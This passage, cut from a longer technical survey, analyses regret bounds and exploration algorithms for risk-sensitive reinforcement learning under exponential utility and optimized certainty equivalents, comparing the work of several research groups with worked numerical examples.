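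The first algorithm, RODI-MF, moves probability c from the lowest returns in the estimated distribution to the highest return that is still possible. The new distribution is at least as good as any distribution whose cumulative probabilities differ from the estimate by at most c. This holds whether β is positive or negative, so a risk-averse learner does not have to subtract its bonus or use a floor to keep the logarithm defined.

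The second algorithm, RODI-MB, changes the transition probabilities before it forms the mixture. It sorts the next states by estimated value and moves probability c/2 from the worst ones to the best one. "MF" and "MB" stand for model-free and model-based, but both algorithms weight next states by their observed frequencies. They differ in where they introduce optimism.

Suppose β = 0.5 and H = 10, four steps remain after the current decision, and the decision earns no reward. Half of the visits led to a state worth exactly 2 and half to a state worth 0. With c = 0.2, the methods give these estimates:

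| Method | Change to the estimate | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| No optimism | none | 1.24 |
| RODI-MB | moves 0.1 of probability from the state worth 0 to the state worth 2 | 1.42 |
| RODI-MF | moves 0.2 of probability from a return of 0 to a return of 4 | 2.29 |
| RSVI2 | adds 0.2 × (exp(2.5) − 1) to the exponentiated value | 2.82 |
| RSVI | adds 0.2 × (exp(5) − 1) to the exponentiated value | 5 (the cap) |

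Liang and Luo prove for positive β that the four optimistic methods always rank in this order when they have the same data.

Much of the difference comes from RSVI2's bonus and has little to do with distributions. The bonus treats the immediate reward as uncertain, although one visit reveals it. Treating the reward as known reduces the multiplier from exp(2.5) − 1 to exp(2) − 1, and RSVI2's estimate becomes 2.29, the same as RODI-MF's. RODI-MF also moves twice as much probability as necessary. The true and estimated probabilities both sum to 1, so overestimates and underestimates each account for half of the total error. Moving c/2 would therefore be enough, and would lower RODI-MF's estimate to 1.83.

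Liang and Luo prove that RODI-MB chooses the same policies as ROVI, an algorithm that plans with the same altered transition probabilities but stores only one exponentiated value per state and step. RODI-MB's policies can therefore be computed without distributions. Their pseudocode for ROVI takes the largest exponentiated value in each state for either sign of β, but an implementation should take the smallest when β is negative.

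### The cost of storing distributions

RODI-MF stores full return distributions, which grow quickly. Each step backwards can multiply the number of distinct returns by S, so a distribution at the first step can have S^(H−1) of them. With 10 states and a horizon of 10, that is up to a billion returns for a single state.

Liang and Luo avoid this growth by replacing each distribution with one that has only two outcomes, 0 and M, where M is the most reward the remaining steps can give. They choose the probability q of M so that the entropic value V stays the same:

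q = (exp(βV) − 1)/(exp(βM) − 1).

This makes q the exponentiated value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The compressed algorithm therefore stores one number per entry, as RSVI2 does, and has a running time of the same order.

It has two versions, RODI-PTO and RODI-OTP. RODI-PTO compresses the distribution first, then adds optimism by increasing q by c. Its estimates equal RSVI2's once c is small enough that q stays below 1. RODI-OTP adds optimism before compressing, while the immediate reward is still separate from the uncertain future reward, so it avoids RSVI2's unnecessary allowance for the immediate reward.

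### A clearer proof of the same bound

RODI-MF and RODI-MB have the same regret bound as RSVI2, of order ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · H√(S²AK) up to logarithms, but the distributional proof explains the exponential factor differently. If F and G are two distributions of returns between 0 and M, then

|E_F[exp(βR)] − E_G[exp(βR)]| ≤ |exp(βM) − 1| · sup |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities of a return of at most x. The constant is the best possible, because two distributions on the outcomes 0 and M reach it. With M = H − h + 1, it is also the doubly decaying multiplier in RSVI2's bonus. The factor (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β| in the regret bound is the corresponding constant for the entropic value itself: it limits how much the value can change for a given error in the distribution.

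The proof multiplies this worst-case constant by an error of order √(S/N) for both algorithms, so the bound does not improve with the smaller estimates that RODI-MB produces in a particular problem.

Liang and Luo suggest choosing |β| of order 1/H, which makes the exponential factor proportional to H. The objective is still risk-sensitive at this scale. With H = 10 and β = 0.1, the coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth 6.2, compared with a mean of 5.

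### Does less optimism mean less regret?

Liang and Luo tested the algorithms on a problem with S = A = H = 5 and β = −1.1. Four of the actions lead with equal probability to a state with a reward of 1 or a state with no reward. The fifth leads to a state with a reward of 0.4 with probability 0.999. The four risky actions have a higher mean reward, 0.5, but at this β a risky step is worth 0.37 and a safe step is worth 0.40.

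RODI-MB had the lowest regret, followed by RODI-MF, RODI-OTP and RODI-PTO. RSVI2 was close to RODI-PTO, RSVI was worse, and the risk-neutral algorithm UCBVI had the highest regret. Liang and Luo describe RODI-OTP's improvement over RSVI2 as an order of magnitude.

This matches the ranking by optimism, since smaller optimistic estimates give a smaller upper bound on regret. But a smaller bound does not prove that the regret is smaller. The ranking assumes that the algorithms have the same data, and they collect different data as soon as they choose different actions. The experiment also used a single small problem, designed so that the risk-neutral choice would be wrong.

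### OCE-VI and a wider family of risk measures

Estimating transition probabilities has a clearer advantage when the objective is not exponential utility. With exponential utility, RSVI can learn from a plain average because the exponentiated value is linear in the transition probabilities. Many other risk measures have no such linear form, but a planner can still compute them from estimated probabilities.

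Xu, Gao and He use this in OCE-VI, the algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. It covers the same family of risk measures as their lower bound, the optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs):

OCE(X) = max over λ of { λ + E[u(X − λ)] },

where the utility function u is concave and nondecreasing, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. Taking u(t) = t gives the mean. Other choices give a mean-variance measure or the average of the worst outcomes.

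For the entropic measure with negative β, take u(t) = (exp(βt) − 1)/β. The expression to maximise is then

λ + (exp(−βλ) E[exp(βX)] − 1)/β.

Setting the derivative of the OCE objective with respect to λ to zero gives exp(βλ) = E[exp(βX)], so the best λ is (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]. At that λ, the expected-utility term E[u(X − λ)] is zero, and the OCE equals the entropic value. For positive β, u is convex and the definition uses a minimum over λ.

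OCE-VI applies an optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) to the next state's value at every step. For most utilities other than the exponential, this objective differs from an OCE of the total reward. Wang, Liang and colleagues apply an OCE to the total reward in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, using risk-neutral algorithms on an enlarged state.

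Before each episode, OCE-VI works backwards and computes

Q_h(s, a) = min{ r_h(s, a) + OCE(V_{h+1}) + b_h(s, a), H − h + 1 },

where the OCE uses the estimated transition probabilities. The bonus is

b_h(s, a) = |u(−(H − h))| · √(2 log(SAHK/δ)/N).

For exponential utility, the first factor is (exp(|β|(H − h)) − 1)/|β|. A more risk-averse learner therefore needs a larger bonus. With five steps left after the current one, the factor is 6.5 at β = −0.1 and 147 at β = −1.

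This bonus, like RSQ's, has no √S factor because it only has to cover the error for the fixed optimal value function. The regret bound still includes √S because the proof must also control the error for the learner's estimates.

### Where the exponent |β|H²/4 comes from

Xu, Gao and He prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the expected regret of OCE-VI is at most

Σ_h |u(−(H − h))| · √(Π_{i<h} u'(−(H − i))) · S√(AK).

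The first factor comes from the bonus, and the product comes from how errors pass backwards. Because an OCE is concave, an error in the next state's value raises the current value by at most the error's average under altered transition probabilities, each equal to the true probability times a weight. For exponential utility, these are the tilted probabilities that the adversary chooses in the robust-control game.

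At step i a weight can be as large as u'(−(H − i)), which for exponential utility is exp(|β|(H − i)). Multiplying the largest weights from all the steps gives

exp(|β|((H − 1) + (H − 2) + ... + 1)) = exp(|β|H(H − 1)/2).

The learner collects its data under the true probabilities, so the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to convert an average under the altered probabilities into one under the true ones. This leaves the square root of the average squared product of weights. The product has an average of 1, so its average square is at most its largest possible value. Taking the square root halves the exponent to |β|H(H − 1)/4, which Xu, Gao and He round to |β|H²/4.

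For exponential utility this is much too pessimistic because, as in the 2020 proof, the weights cannot all be at their largest in the same episode, and their product never exceeds exp(|β|H). Using that limit in Xu, Gao and He's proof would reduce the total exponent, including the bonus, to about 3|β|H/2. They limit each weight separately because their theorem covers all utilities in the family, and the limit on the product holds only for exponential utility. The exponential Bellman equation, which gave RSVI2 its smaller exponent, does not extend to general utilities either.

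A bonus based on estimated variances, like UCBVI's, does not close the gap in the analysis of OCE-VI. The relevant variances are those of u(V* − λ), which has no Bellman recursion, so the risk-neutral argument for summing them over an episode does not apply. OCE-VI therefore has a worse proven bound than RSVI2 for exponential utility. Its theoretical advantage is that it covers more objectives, including recursive mean-variance, for which it gives the first regret bounds.

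### The experiments on random problems

OCE-VI did better in experiments than its bound suggests. Xu, Gao and He compared it with RSVI2 and RSQ2 on randomly generated MDPs at β = −0.6. They drew each next-state distribution from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 0.1, which usually puts most of the probability on a few states. Each reward was zero with probability 85% and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The learner knew the rewards but not the transition probabilities.

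| | Smaller problem | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon H | 3 | 6 |
| States S | 6 | 20 |
| Actions A | 3 | 3 |
| Episodes K | 1 million | 10 million |
| Largest exponential weight, exp(\|β\|H) | 6 | 37 |

They averaged regret over 30 runs, and the confidence intervals were too narrow to see on their plots. OCE-VI had lower regret than RSVI2 in both problems, and they conclude that it can outperform the 2021 algorithms on random MDPs.

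OCE-VI may have benefited from having no √S in its bonus and from setting the bonus to zero at the last step, where nothing random remains but RSVI2 still adds one. However, OCE-VI's bonus always assumes the greatest possible sensitivity to errors, while the effect of RSVI2's bonus on a value depends on the current estimate. The experiment does not separate these effects. The result also depends on the constant in RSVI2's bonus, which the theorem by Fei and colleagues leaves unspecified.

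The 30 runs measure variation between repetitions on one random problem of each size, so they give little evidence about other problems. Both problems were also far from the worst case. Because most rewards were zero and β was modest, a rare failure did much less harm than in the problems used to prove the lower bounds.

### Risk measures with limited sensitivity

*Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2024) extends the approach beyond OCEs. It applies a risk measure at every step and requires the measure to be Lipschitz, meaning that its values for two distributions differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. Some measures from behavioural economics that combine risk aversion with risk seeking meet this condition.

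They use two distances between distributions: the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities and the total area between the cumulative curves. For the entropic risk measure with returns between 0 and M, the Lipschitz constants under these distances are (exp(|β|M) − 1)/|β| and exp(|β|M), respectively.

The first algorithm, UCBVI-DRM, estimates the transition probabilities and uses the first constant in its bonus. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the cumulative probabilities estimated from N samples are rarely wrong by more than about 1/√N, however many values the variable can take. The bonus therefore has no √S factor for either sign of β. This improves on OCE-VI, whose bonus needs that factor when β is positive. The second algorithm, OVI-DRM, moves probability to the best next state, as RODI-MB does.

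Both have a regret bound in which the second constant multiplies at every step. For exponential utility, the exponent is about |β|H²/2, twice that of OCE-VI, whose smaller exponent comes from a change to altered probabilities that relies on the special form of an OCE. When the measure is an OCE, UCBVI-DRM reduces to OCE-VI and has the same smaller bound.

The next table compares the bounds at β = −0.5, H = 10, S = 10 and A = 4, leaving out constants and logarithms. For OCE-VI and the general Lipschitz bound, it uses the full sum over steps.

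| Bound | Main term of the exponent | Multiple of √K |
|---|---|---|
| RSVI, end of the proof | \|β\|H² | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| General Lipschitz measures | \|β\|H²/2 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| OCE-VI | \|β\|H²/4 | 9 × 10⁶ |
| RSVI2, RODI-MF and RODI-MB | \|β\|H | 59,000 |

UCBVI-DRM and OVI-DRM have the same general bound, but OVI-DRM had much lower regret in Liang and Luo's experiment. They ran both algorithms for 10,000 episodes under the entropic measure, with S = 3, A = 12, H = 10 and β = −1.5.

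This is unsurprising given the size of the bonus. At the first step, UCBVI-DRM multiplies the sampling error by (exp(13.5) − 1)/1.5, or about 486,000. Even if the learner took the same first action in all 10,000 episodes, the printed formula would still give a bonus above 13,000, although the total reward cannot exceed 10. The bonus therefore outweighs anything the learner has observed about its first action. OVI-DRM needs an extra sort for each state-action pair, but it only moves probability between next states, so its estimates never exceed the maximum reward possible in the remaining steps.

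## Which problems are easier than the worst case?

The regret bounds discussed so far depend only on β and the size of the problem, so they must hold for the hardest MDP of that size. Many tasks are easier. The rare outcome that makes learning slow may be absent, or one action may be so much better than the rest that a rough estimate is enough to find it. *Cascaded Gaps* (Fei and Xu, 2022) bounds regret in terms of the margin between the best action and the others. Hu and Leung bound it in terms of how much the exponentiated values vary randomly.

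The gap between actions and the variance of returns already matter to a risk-neutral learner. Suppose an action's expected return is Δ below the best action's, and its returns have variance σ². Over K episodes, the learner needs about (σ²/Δ²) log K tries to rule the action out. Each try adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about (σ²/Δ) log K. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) proves a risk-neutral lower bound of this form, with one such term for each suboptimal choice. As K grows from 10,000 to 100 million, log K only doubles, while √K grows a hundredfold.

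### Why ordinary gaps do not add up

In an MDP, the sub-optimality gap of action a in state s at step h is

V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a),

where V* and Q* are optimal values. It is the loss from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. For a risk-neutral learner, the shortfall of a whole policy is the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it takes. A regret proof can therefore count mistakes and multiply by their gaps.

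Under exponential utility, this sum no longer equals the loss in value. Suppose 1% of episodes reach a state where the learner chooses between a return of 10 and a return of 9, and all other episodes return 0. Choosing 9 has a gap of 1, so the expected sum of gaps is 0.01. But at β = 0.5, that choice lowers the entropic value of the episode from 1.81 to 1.27, a loss of 0.54. The loss is much larger than the sum because the rare state contributes much of E[exp(βR)], and the ordinary gap doesn't reflect that contribution.

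### Cascaded gaps

Fei and Xu measure the gap between exponentiated values and include the reward C that the learner has collected before step h. For positive β, their cascaded gap is

exp(βC) · (exp(βV*_h(s)) − exp(βQ*_h(s, a)))/β.

For negative β, the gap is the same expression multiplied by exp(|β|H), which offsets the small size of the exponentials. As β → 0, both versions reduce to the ordinary gap.

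In the example, the cascaded gap of choosing 9 is (exp(5) − exp(4.5))/0.5 = 117. The learner faces the choice in 1% of episodes, so the expected gap is 1.17. This equals the policy's exponentiated shortfall at the start of the episode, (exp(βV*) − exp(βV^π))/β. The expected cascaded gaps along an episode add up to this shortfall in every MDP because of the exponential Bellman equation. The exponentiated shortfall is never smaller than the true one, which is 0.54 here, so a bound on the sum of cascaded gaps is also a bound on regret.

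The same mistake can have very different gaps, depending on what came before. Take H = 10 and a last step at which the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0:

| β | Ordinary gap | Cascaded gap after collecting 0 | Cascaded gap after collecting 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 117 | 1.3 |
| → 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 117 |

Mistakes do the most harm at the end of a good episode if the learner is risk-seeking, and at the end of a bad episode if it is risk-averse.

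Fei and Xu intended the factor exp(|β|H) to keep gaps at the same order for both signs of β. They illustrate this with a task in which every reward is 1 except after a wrong action at the last step, and state that the gap is of order (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β| for either sign. For negative β, however, the gap is (exp(|β|) − 1)/|β|, which does not grow with H. The last column of the table shows this task with H = 10. The regret theorems do not rely on the example.

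### Logarithmic regret

Let Δ_min be the smallest cascaded gap above zero, over all states, actions, steps and histories, and let

L = (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|,

which is the largest value a cascaded gap can take. Fei and Xu analyse RSVI2 and RSQ2 without changing either algorithm. Leaving out constants, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most

(L²/Δ_min) · H³S²A · log²(HSAK/δ) for RSVI2,

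(L²/Δ_min) · H⁴SA · log(HSAK/δ) for RSQ2.

The proof for RSVI2 bounds how many mistakes of a given size the learner can make. If the learner's shortfall at some step has a cascaded size of at least ρ in each of M episodes, these shortfalls add up to at least ρM. They arise because the learner's estimates were too high, and the earlier analysis of RSVI2 shows that its overestimates in any M episodes add up to at most about L√(H²S²AM). Hence M is at most about L²H²S²A/ρ², and mistakes of size about ρ contribute at most L²H²S²A/ρ. Fei and Xu add up this bound over the sizes Δ_min, 2Δ_min, 4Δ_min and so on. Each term is half the one before, so the total is at most twice the term for Δ_min. Summing over the H steps gives the third factor of H.

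Both RSVI2 bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. The logarithmic bound is smaller than L√(H²S²AK) when K exceeds about L²H⁴S²A/Δ_min², ignoring logarithms. With β = 0.5, H = 10, ten states and four actions, L is 295. The threshold is then about 350 billion episodes if Δ_min = 1, and 4 million if Δ_min has its largest possible value, 295.

Fei and Xu describe the result as an exponential improvement when Δ_min is a fixed fraction of L. The improvement is in the dependence on K, which drops from √K to log K, but the bound still has a factor of L. If Δ_min is of order 1, that factor becomes L², which doubles the exponent from |β|H to 2|β|H.

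They also claim an exponential improvement in |β| and H for the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of optimal. The gap-free bound is proportional to L²/ε² and the new one to L²/(Δ_min ε), which is smaller by a factor of Δ_min/ε. This factor reaches L only when ε is at most Δ_min/L, which is 0.003 in the example with Δ_min = 1. For an ordinary gap, the improvement is therefore exponential only if ε is exponentially small.

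For |β| ≤ 1/H, L is at most 1.72H and both regret bounds become polynomial in H, apart from any dependence hidden in Δ_min.

### How close is the lower bound?

The lower bound of Fei and Xu uses the familiar pair of actions with a rare payment or a rare failure. For |β|(H − 1) ≥ log 4 and Δ_min ≤ 1/(8|β|), they show that any algorithm can have expected regret of at least order

(exp(|β|(H − 1)) − 1)/(|β|²Δ_min)

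at a number of episodes K of order (exp(|β|(H − 1)) − 1)/(|β|²Δ_min²).

Substituting this K turns the bound into about exp(|β|(H − 1)/2) √K/|β|, which is the two-action lower bound from 2020 without its logarithm. So the theorem is the worst-case bound evaluated at the K where the learner can just begin to detect the gap. Regret cannot fall as K grows, so the bound also holds for larger K, but it does not prove that regret keeps growing like log K.

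At |β| = 0.5 and H = 10, the exponential part of the upper bound is 244 times that of the lower bound, although the abstract calls the upper bounds nearly optimal. Fei and Xu acknowledge this excess, which is of order exp(|β|(H − 1)), and leave open whether it is necessary.

### Does a task have large gaps?

A large Δ_min means that every possible mistake is serious, at every step and after every history. The table shows how restrictive this condition is. If a risk-seeking learner can reach the last step with no reward and still lose one unit there, Δ_min is at most 1.3, however much reward other mistakes lose. The same limit applies to a risk-averse learner that can make this mistake after collecting almost the maximum reward. Tasks with a single decisive choice at the start fit the condition best.

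Near-ties between actions are the other obstacle. If the actions are doses of a drug and two neighbouring doses work almost equally well, Δ_min is tiny and the logarithmic bound is too large to be useful, even though choosing the slightly worse dose does almost no harm. One such pair has this effect even in a state the learner hardly ever visits, because the bound uses only the smallest gap, wherever it occurs. Identical actions don't cause this problem, because Δ_min excludes gaps of zero.

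Neither algorithm requires the value of Δ_min. However, a designer usually cannot compute the guarantee in advance, because the gaps depend on the optimal values, which are unknown before learning. The designer could rule out small gaps only by knowing the structure of the task, for instance that each wrong choice ends the episode.

### Estimating with a reference value

Hu and Leung change the algorithm as well as the analysis. They start from UCB-Advantage, a risk-neutral Q-learning algorithm that Zhang, Zhou and Ji published in 2020. UCB-Advantage makes better use of old visits than RSQ2, whose learning rate adds an extra factor of √H to the bonus.

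The algorithm groups the visits to each state-action pair into stages and updates the estimate only when a stage ends. Each stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. With H = 10, a million visits produce about 120 updates, and the latest stage contains about 9% of all visits.

The algorithm also keeps a reference value V^ref for each state, which it fixes once it has visited the state often enough. For positive β, it then estimates the mean of exp(βV_{h+1}) in two parts:

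1. It averages exp(βV^ref_{h+1}) over all visits. The reference no longer changes, so old visits are as useful as new ones.
2. It averages the difference exp(βV_{h+1}) − exp(βV^ref_{h+1}) over the latest stage only. This uses few visits, but the difference is small, so its average has little noise.

The bonus depends on the estimated variance of each part, whereas RSQ2's bonus allows for the full range of exponentiated values. The algorithm also computes a plain average over the latest stage with a range-based bonus, and uses whichever estimate is lower.

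For either sign of β and sufficiently large K, the regret in every MDP is at most

L · √(H²SAK),

up to constants and logarithms. This is smaller by √H than the corrected bound for RSQ2 and by √S than the bound for RSVI2. With |β| = 0.5, H = 10, ten states and four actions, it is 18,600√K, against 59,000√K for either of the others. As β → 0 it becomes √(H⁴SAK), which is still √H above the risk-neutral minimax rate that the original UCB-Advantage attains.

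"Sufficiently large" is a severe condition. The algorithm resets its reference value, V^ref, twice, after numbers of visits that Hu and Leung take to be proportional to exp(4βH)H³SA/α², where α is the desired accuracy on the exponential scale. In the example with β = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first reset comes after about 5 × 10¹⁰ visits to a state and the second after about 9 × 10²¹. Until the first reset, V^ref stays at its starting value of H, and the two parts of the estimate add up to the plain average over the latest stage. In any run a computer could complete, the algorithm would therefore base each update on about 9% of its data.

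### Keeping the denominator

The larger gain comes from a different inequality in the proof. In place of log x − log y ≤ x − y, which the proof for RSVI2 uses, Hu and Leung use

ln x − ln y ≤ (x − y)/y, for x ≥ y > 0.

In the earlier example where the learner estimated a value of 6 as 7, the old inequality bounded the difference by 26. Dividing by y = exp(3) = 20.1 lowers this bound to 1.3, close to the true difference of 1.

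Hu and Leung apply the inequality at every step, with the mean of exp(βV*_{h+1}) as y. The sampling error of an average over N visits is roughly the standard deviation divided by √N. After division by the mean, what matters is the coefficient of variation,

c_{h+1} = the largest value, over s and a, of (standard deviation of exp(βV*_{h+1}(s')))/(mean of exp(βV*_{h+1}(s'))).

This ratio also determined the regret in the two-action lower bound. The ratio is at most of order exp(|β|(H − h)/2), the square root of the range exp(|β|(H − h)), because the standard deviation can be large relative to the mean only when an outcome is rare, and that rarity limits the standard deviation.

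The ratio can rise even when the variance falls. With β = 0.5 and a payment of 10, reducing the chance of payment from one in two to one in 148 episodes lowers the standard deviation of exp(βR) from 74 to 12. The mean falls proportionally more, from 75 to 2, so the ratio rises from 0.99 to 6. Hu and Leung contrast this with the risk-neutral bound of Zanette and Brunskill (2019), which always grows with the variance of the next state's value.

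For negative β, the denominator in the inequality is the learner's estimate. Optimism pushes this estimate below the true mean, and it could come close to zero. Hu and Leung add another lower limit based on the reference values, and show that the estimate is much too low on only a bounded number of visits.

### How errors pass between steps

Errors in value must still pass from each step to the one before. Hu and Leung bound the magnification by

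λ_{h+1} = the largest value of exp(βV^π_{h+1}(s'))/E[exp(βV^π_{h+1})],

over all policies, states, actions and possible next states s'. This is how much the exponential objective can raise the weight of one next state above its actual probability. Write Λ_{h−1} for the product λ_2 · ... · λ_h, with Λ_0 = 1. For sufficiently large K, the regret is then also at most

(1/|β|) · max over h of {Λ_{h−1} c_{h+1}} · √(max{SA, H} · H²K),

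up to constants and logarithms. Hu and Leung set c_{H+1} to 1, although nothing random remains after the last step, so the maximum is never below Λ_{H−1}.

The bound is small when each transition has a limited effect. Suppose a shop assistant serves one customer per step, and each customer is equally likely to be one of two types, regardless of what happened before. The state then affects only the current step's reward, so the two possible next states differ in value by at most 1 under every policy. At β = 0.5, λ is at most 1.24 and c is at most 0.24. Over ten steps, Λ reaches 7.2, and the formula with S = 10 and A = 4 gives a bound of 910√K instead of 18,600√K.

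On the two-action problem it helps much less. At β = 0.5 and H = 10, with a payment whose probability is exp(−4.5), the bound is proportional to λ_2, which is 45, while c_2 is only 4.7. In longer problems Λ can exceed exp(|β|H), because it is the product of the largest magnifications from all the steps, as in the analysis of OCE-VI. Hu and Leung say they do not know whether a regret bound must depend on λ.

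### The class where the bounds are said to match

If SA ≥ H and every λ_{h+1} is at most exp(|β|/2)/√H, the regret bound becomes

((exp(|β|(H − 1)/2) − 1)/|β|) · √(HSAK).

The exponent now equals that of the worst-case lower bound. Each step before h contributes a factor of at most exp(|β|/2) to Λ, and the coefficient of variation contributes at most exp(|β|(H − h)/2). These bounds multiply to exp(|β|(H − 1)/2). Hu and Leung conclude that the algorithm matches the lower bound within a "rich class" of MDPs.

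That description is too favorable. A maximum is never below an average, so λ is at least 1, and the condition can hold only if |β| ≥ log H. For H = 10 this means |β| ≥ 2.3, and when |β| is exactly log H, the condition holds only if transitions never affect the value. At |β| = 5, λ may be up to 3.9. The condition then holds if every possible next state has a probability of at least 26%, or if the next states' values never differ by more than 0.27. But a learner with β = −5 values an even chance of 10 or 0 at only 0.14, so it is close to planning for the worst possible outcome.

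More importantly, the hard problems that prove the lower bound are outside the class, with λ about 10¹⁹ at |β| = 5 and H = 10. Within the class, c is also small, because c² is at most λ − 1. The result therefore matches an upper bound for easy problems with a lower bound for hard ones, and leaves open how much regret is unavoidable within the class.

A designer can sometimes verify the condition. In a card game or a simulator with known odds, the smallest transition probability p is known, and λ is at most 1/p. Data alone cannot verify it, because after any finite number of visits there may still be a possible next state too rare to have appeared. Estimates of c have the same problem. If an action gives a reward once in 148 tries on average, a learner that has tried it 50 times has a 71% chance of having seen no reward, in which case it would estimate c as zero. However, like RSVI2 and RSQ2,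 the algorithm needs no such knowledge to run, and the smaller of its two bounds applies automatically.

### A lower bound for each level of variation

Hu and Leung also prove that the coefficient of variation belongs in the bound. Choose any t between 0 and (H − 1)/2, and consider the MDPs in which the largest c_{h+1} is of order exp(|β|t). For large K, some MDP in this class forces a regret of at least order

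(exp(|β|t)/|β|) · √(HSAK).

The construction has S starting states with A actions each. In each state, one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a lasting reward. For β > 0, the chance of reaching that reward is about exp(−2|β|(H − 1 − t)), so a smaller t makes the reward rarer. The bound has the worst-case exponent when t = (H − 1)/2.

The argument for this problem gives √(SAK). Hu and Leung obtain the additional √H by treating each state at each step as a separate state, since transition probabilities may change with the step. But every decision in their problem occurs at the first step. Spreading the decisions over later steps would leave less time to collect reward and reduce the exponent, as in the waiting-and-tree constructions. This affects the power of H and the exact exponent, but regret can still grow in proportion to c.

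Essakine and Vernade state their 2026 bounds in terms of the maximal achievable return, which a designer can often determine from the task. Designers normally can't determine Δ_min or λ this way.

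## Do the upper and lower bounds now match?

By 2023, the best upper bounds on regret for arbitrary MDPs still had the exponent |β|H, while the lower bound had |β|H/2. Hu and Leung had matched the two only for a narrow class of MDPs. Essakine and Vernade closed the gap in a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. Once the number of episodes is large enough, their upper and lower regret bounds have the same exponent, |β|G_max/2, and the same dependence on S, A and K. The regret bounds came from their work on best-policy identification, a related problem.

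### Identification instead of regret

In best-policy identification, the learner explores until it decides to stop, then recommends one policy. That policy's entropic value must be within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity τ is the number of episodes before stopping. Bad episodes count toward τ but carry no other penalty.

A regret bound gives a crude bound on τ. If the regret after K episodes is at most B√K, a policy picked at random from those played has an average shortfall of at most B/√K. By Markov's inequality, the shortfall exceeds ε with probability at most B/(ε√K), which falls to δ when K = B²/(ε²δ²). Because K grows with B², the exponent |β|H in B doubles to 2|β|H, and halving δ quadruples the number of episodes. Earlier upper bounds for a learner with a simulator also had the exponent 2|β|H.

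### How Entropic-BPI works

Essakine and Vernade's algorithm, Entropic-BPI, adapts a risk-neutral method that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from visit counts and works backwards through the steps. Like RSVI2, it computes exponentiated values Z = exp(βV), but it keeps both an upper estimate Z⁺ and a lower estimate Z⁻ of the optimal Z in each state.

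Take β > 0. For an action with reward r and n visits, the upper estimate is

exp(βr) · (mean of Z⁺ + b + (1/H) · mean of (Z⁺ − Z⁻)),

where the means run over the next state under the estimated probabilities and b is the bonus. The lower estimate starts from the mean of Z⁻ and subtracts the other two terms. The algorithm keeps both within the range of possible values and plays the action with the largest upper estimate. For negative β, it plays the action with the smallest lower estimate.

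The bonus has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

b = √(v/n) + (H + S) · exp(β(H − h))/n,

where v is the estimated variance of Z⁺ at the next state. The first part reflects how much the exponentiated value actually varies, while RSVI2's bonus always allows for its full range. The second part does depend on the range, but it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so it matters less and less as visits accumulate. The term with 1/H covers the error from computing the variance with estimated probabilities and values. Over H steps it compounds only to a constant factor.

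The printed limits on these estimates contain a sign error, which an implementation would inherit by copying them. For β > 0, the formula caps the upper estimate at exp(β(H − h − 1)). At the last step this cap is below 1, although every exponentiated value is at least 1. The exponent should be β(H − h + 1), since H − h + 1 steps remain.

To decide when to stop, the algorithm also computes a certificate W, an upper bound on how far the exponentiated value of its current policy falls short of the optimum. The difference Z⁺ − Z⁻ would not do, because Z⁻ is a lower bound on the value of the best policy and the current policy may be worse than that. The certificate therefore follows the current policy π. It is zero after the last step, and at each earlier step

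W_h = exp(βr) · (3b + (1 + 3/H) · mean of W_{h+1}).

With high probability, Z* − Z^π ≤ W_1 at the initial state. The shortfall in entropic value is then

V* − V^π = (1/β) log(1 + (Z* − Z^π)/Z^π) ≤ (1/β) log(1 + W_1/Z^π).

This is at most ε if W_1 ≤ (exp(βε) − 1) Z^π. The learner does not know Z^π, but it knows that Z^π is at least Z⁺ − W_1. Substituting this and solving for W_1 gives the stopping rule: stop when

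W_1 ≤ (1 − exp(−βε)) Z⁺.

At β = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, the learner stops when the certificate falls to 2% of the upper estimate. For negative β, a similar rule uses the lower estimate instead.

### Dividing by the policy's own value

The stopping rule divides the error by Z^π, the mean of exp(βR) under the current policy. The 2021 proof for RSVI2 in effect divided the error by 1, the smallest value exp(βR) can take when β > 0.

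The next table shows why this matters for a policy that returns 10 with some probability and 0 otherwise, at β = 0.5:

| Chance of 10 | Range of exp(βR) | Standard deviation | Mean | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 147 | 74 | 75 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 147 | 44 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 0.67% | 147 | 12 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 147 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Replacing the range with the standard deviation alone would not halve the exponent, because at even odds the standard deviation is half the range. Dividing the range by the mean alone would not halve it either, because the mean is close to 1 when a payment is very rare. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean stays small in both cases.

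Hu and Leung also divided by a mean, but at every step, and then had to multiply the worst magnifications from all the steps. Essakine and Vernade divide only once, by the value at the start of the episode.

### Where the half exponent comes from

Dividing once works because the variances at the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole return. Let v_h now be the true variance of Z^π_{h+1}(s') over the next state. The law of total variance splits the variance of exp(βR_h) into a part that comes from the next state and a part that comes from everything after it. The current reward multiplies both, so

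Var(exp(βR_h)) = exp(2βr_h) · (v_h + E[Var(exp(βR_{h+1}))]).

Applying this from the first step to the last gives

Var(exp(βR)) = Σ_h E[exp(2β(r_1 + ... + r_h)) · v_h].

The certificate unrolls in the same way. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range part of the bonus,

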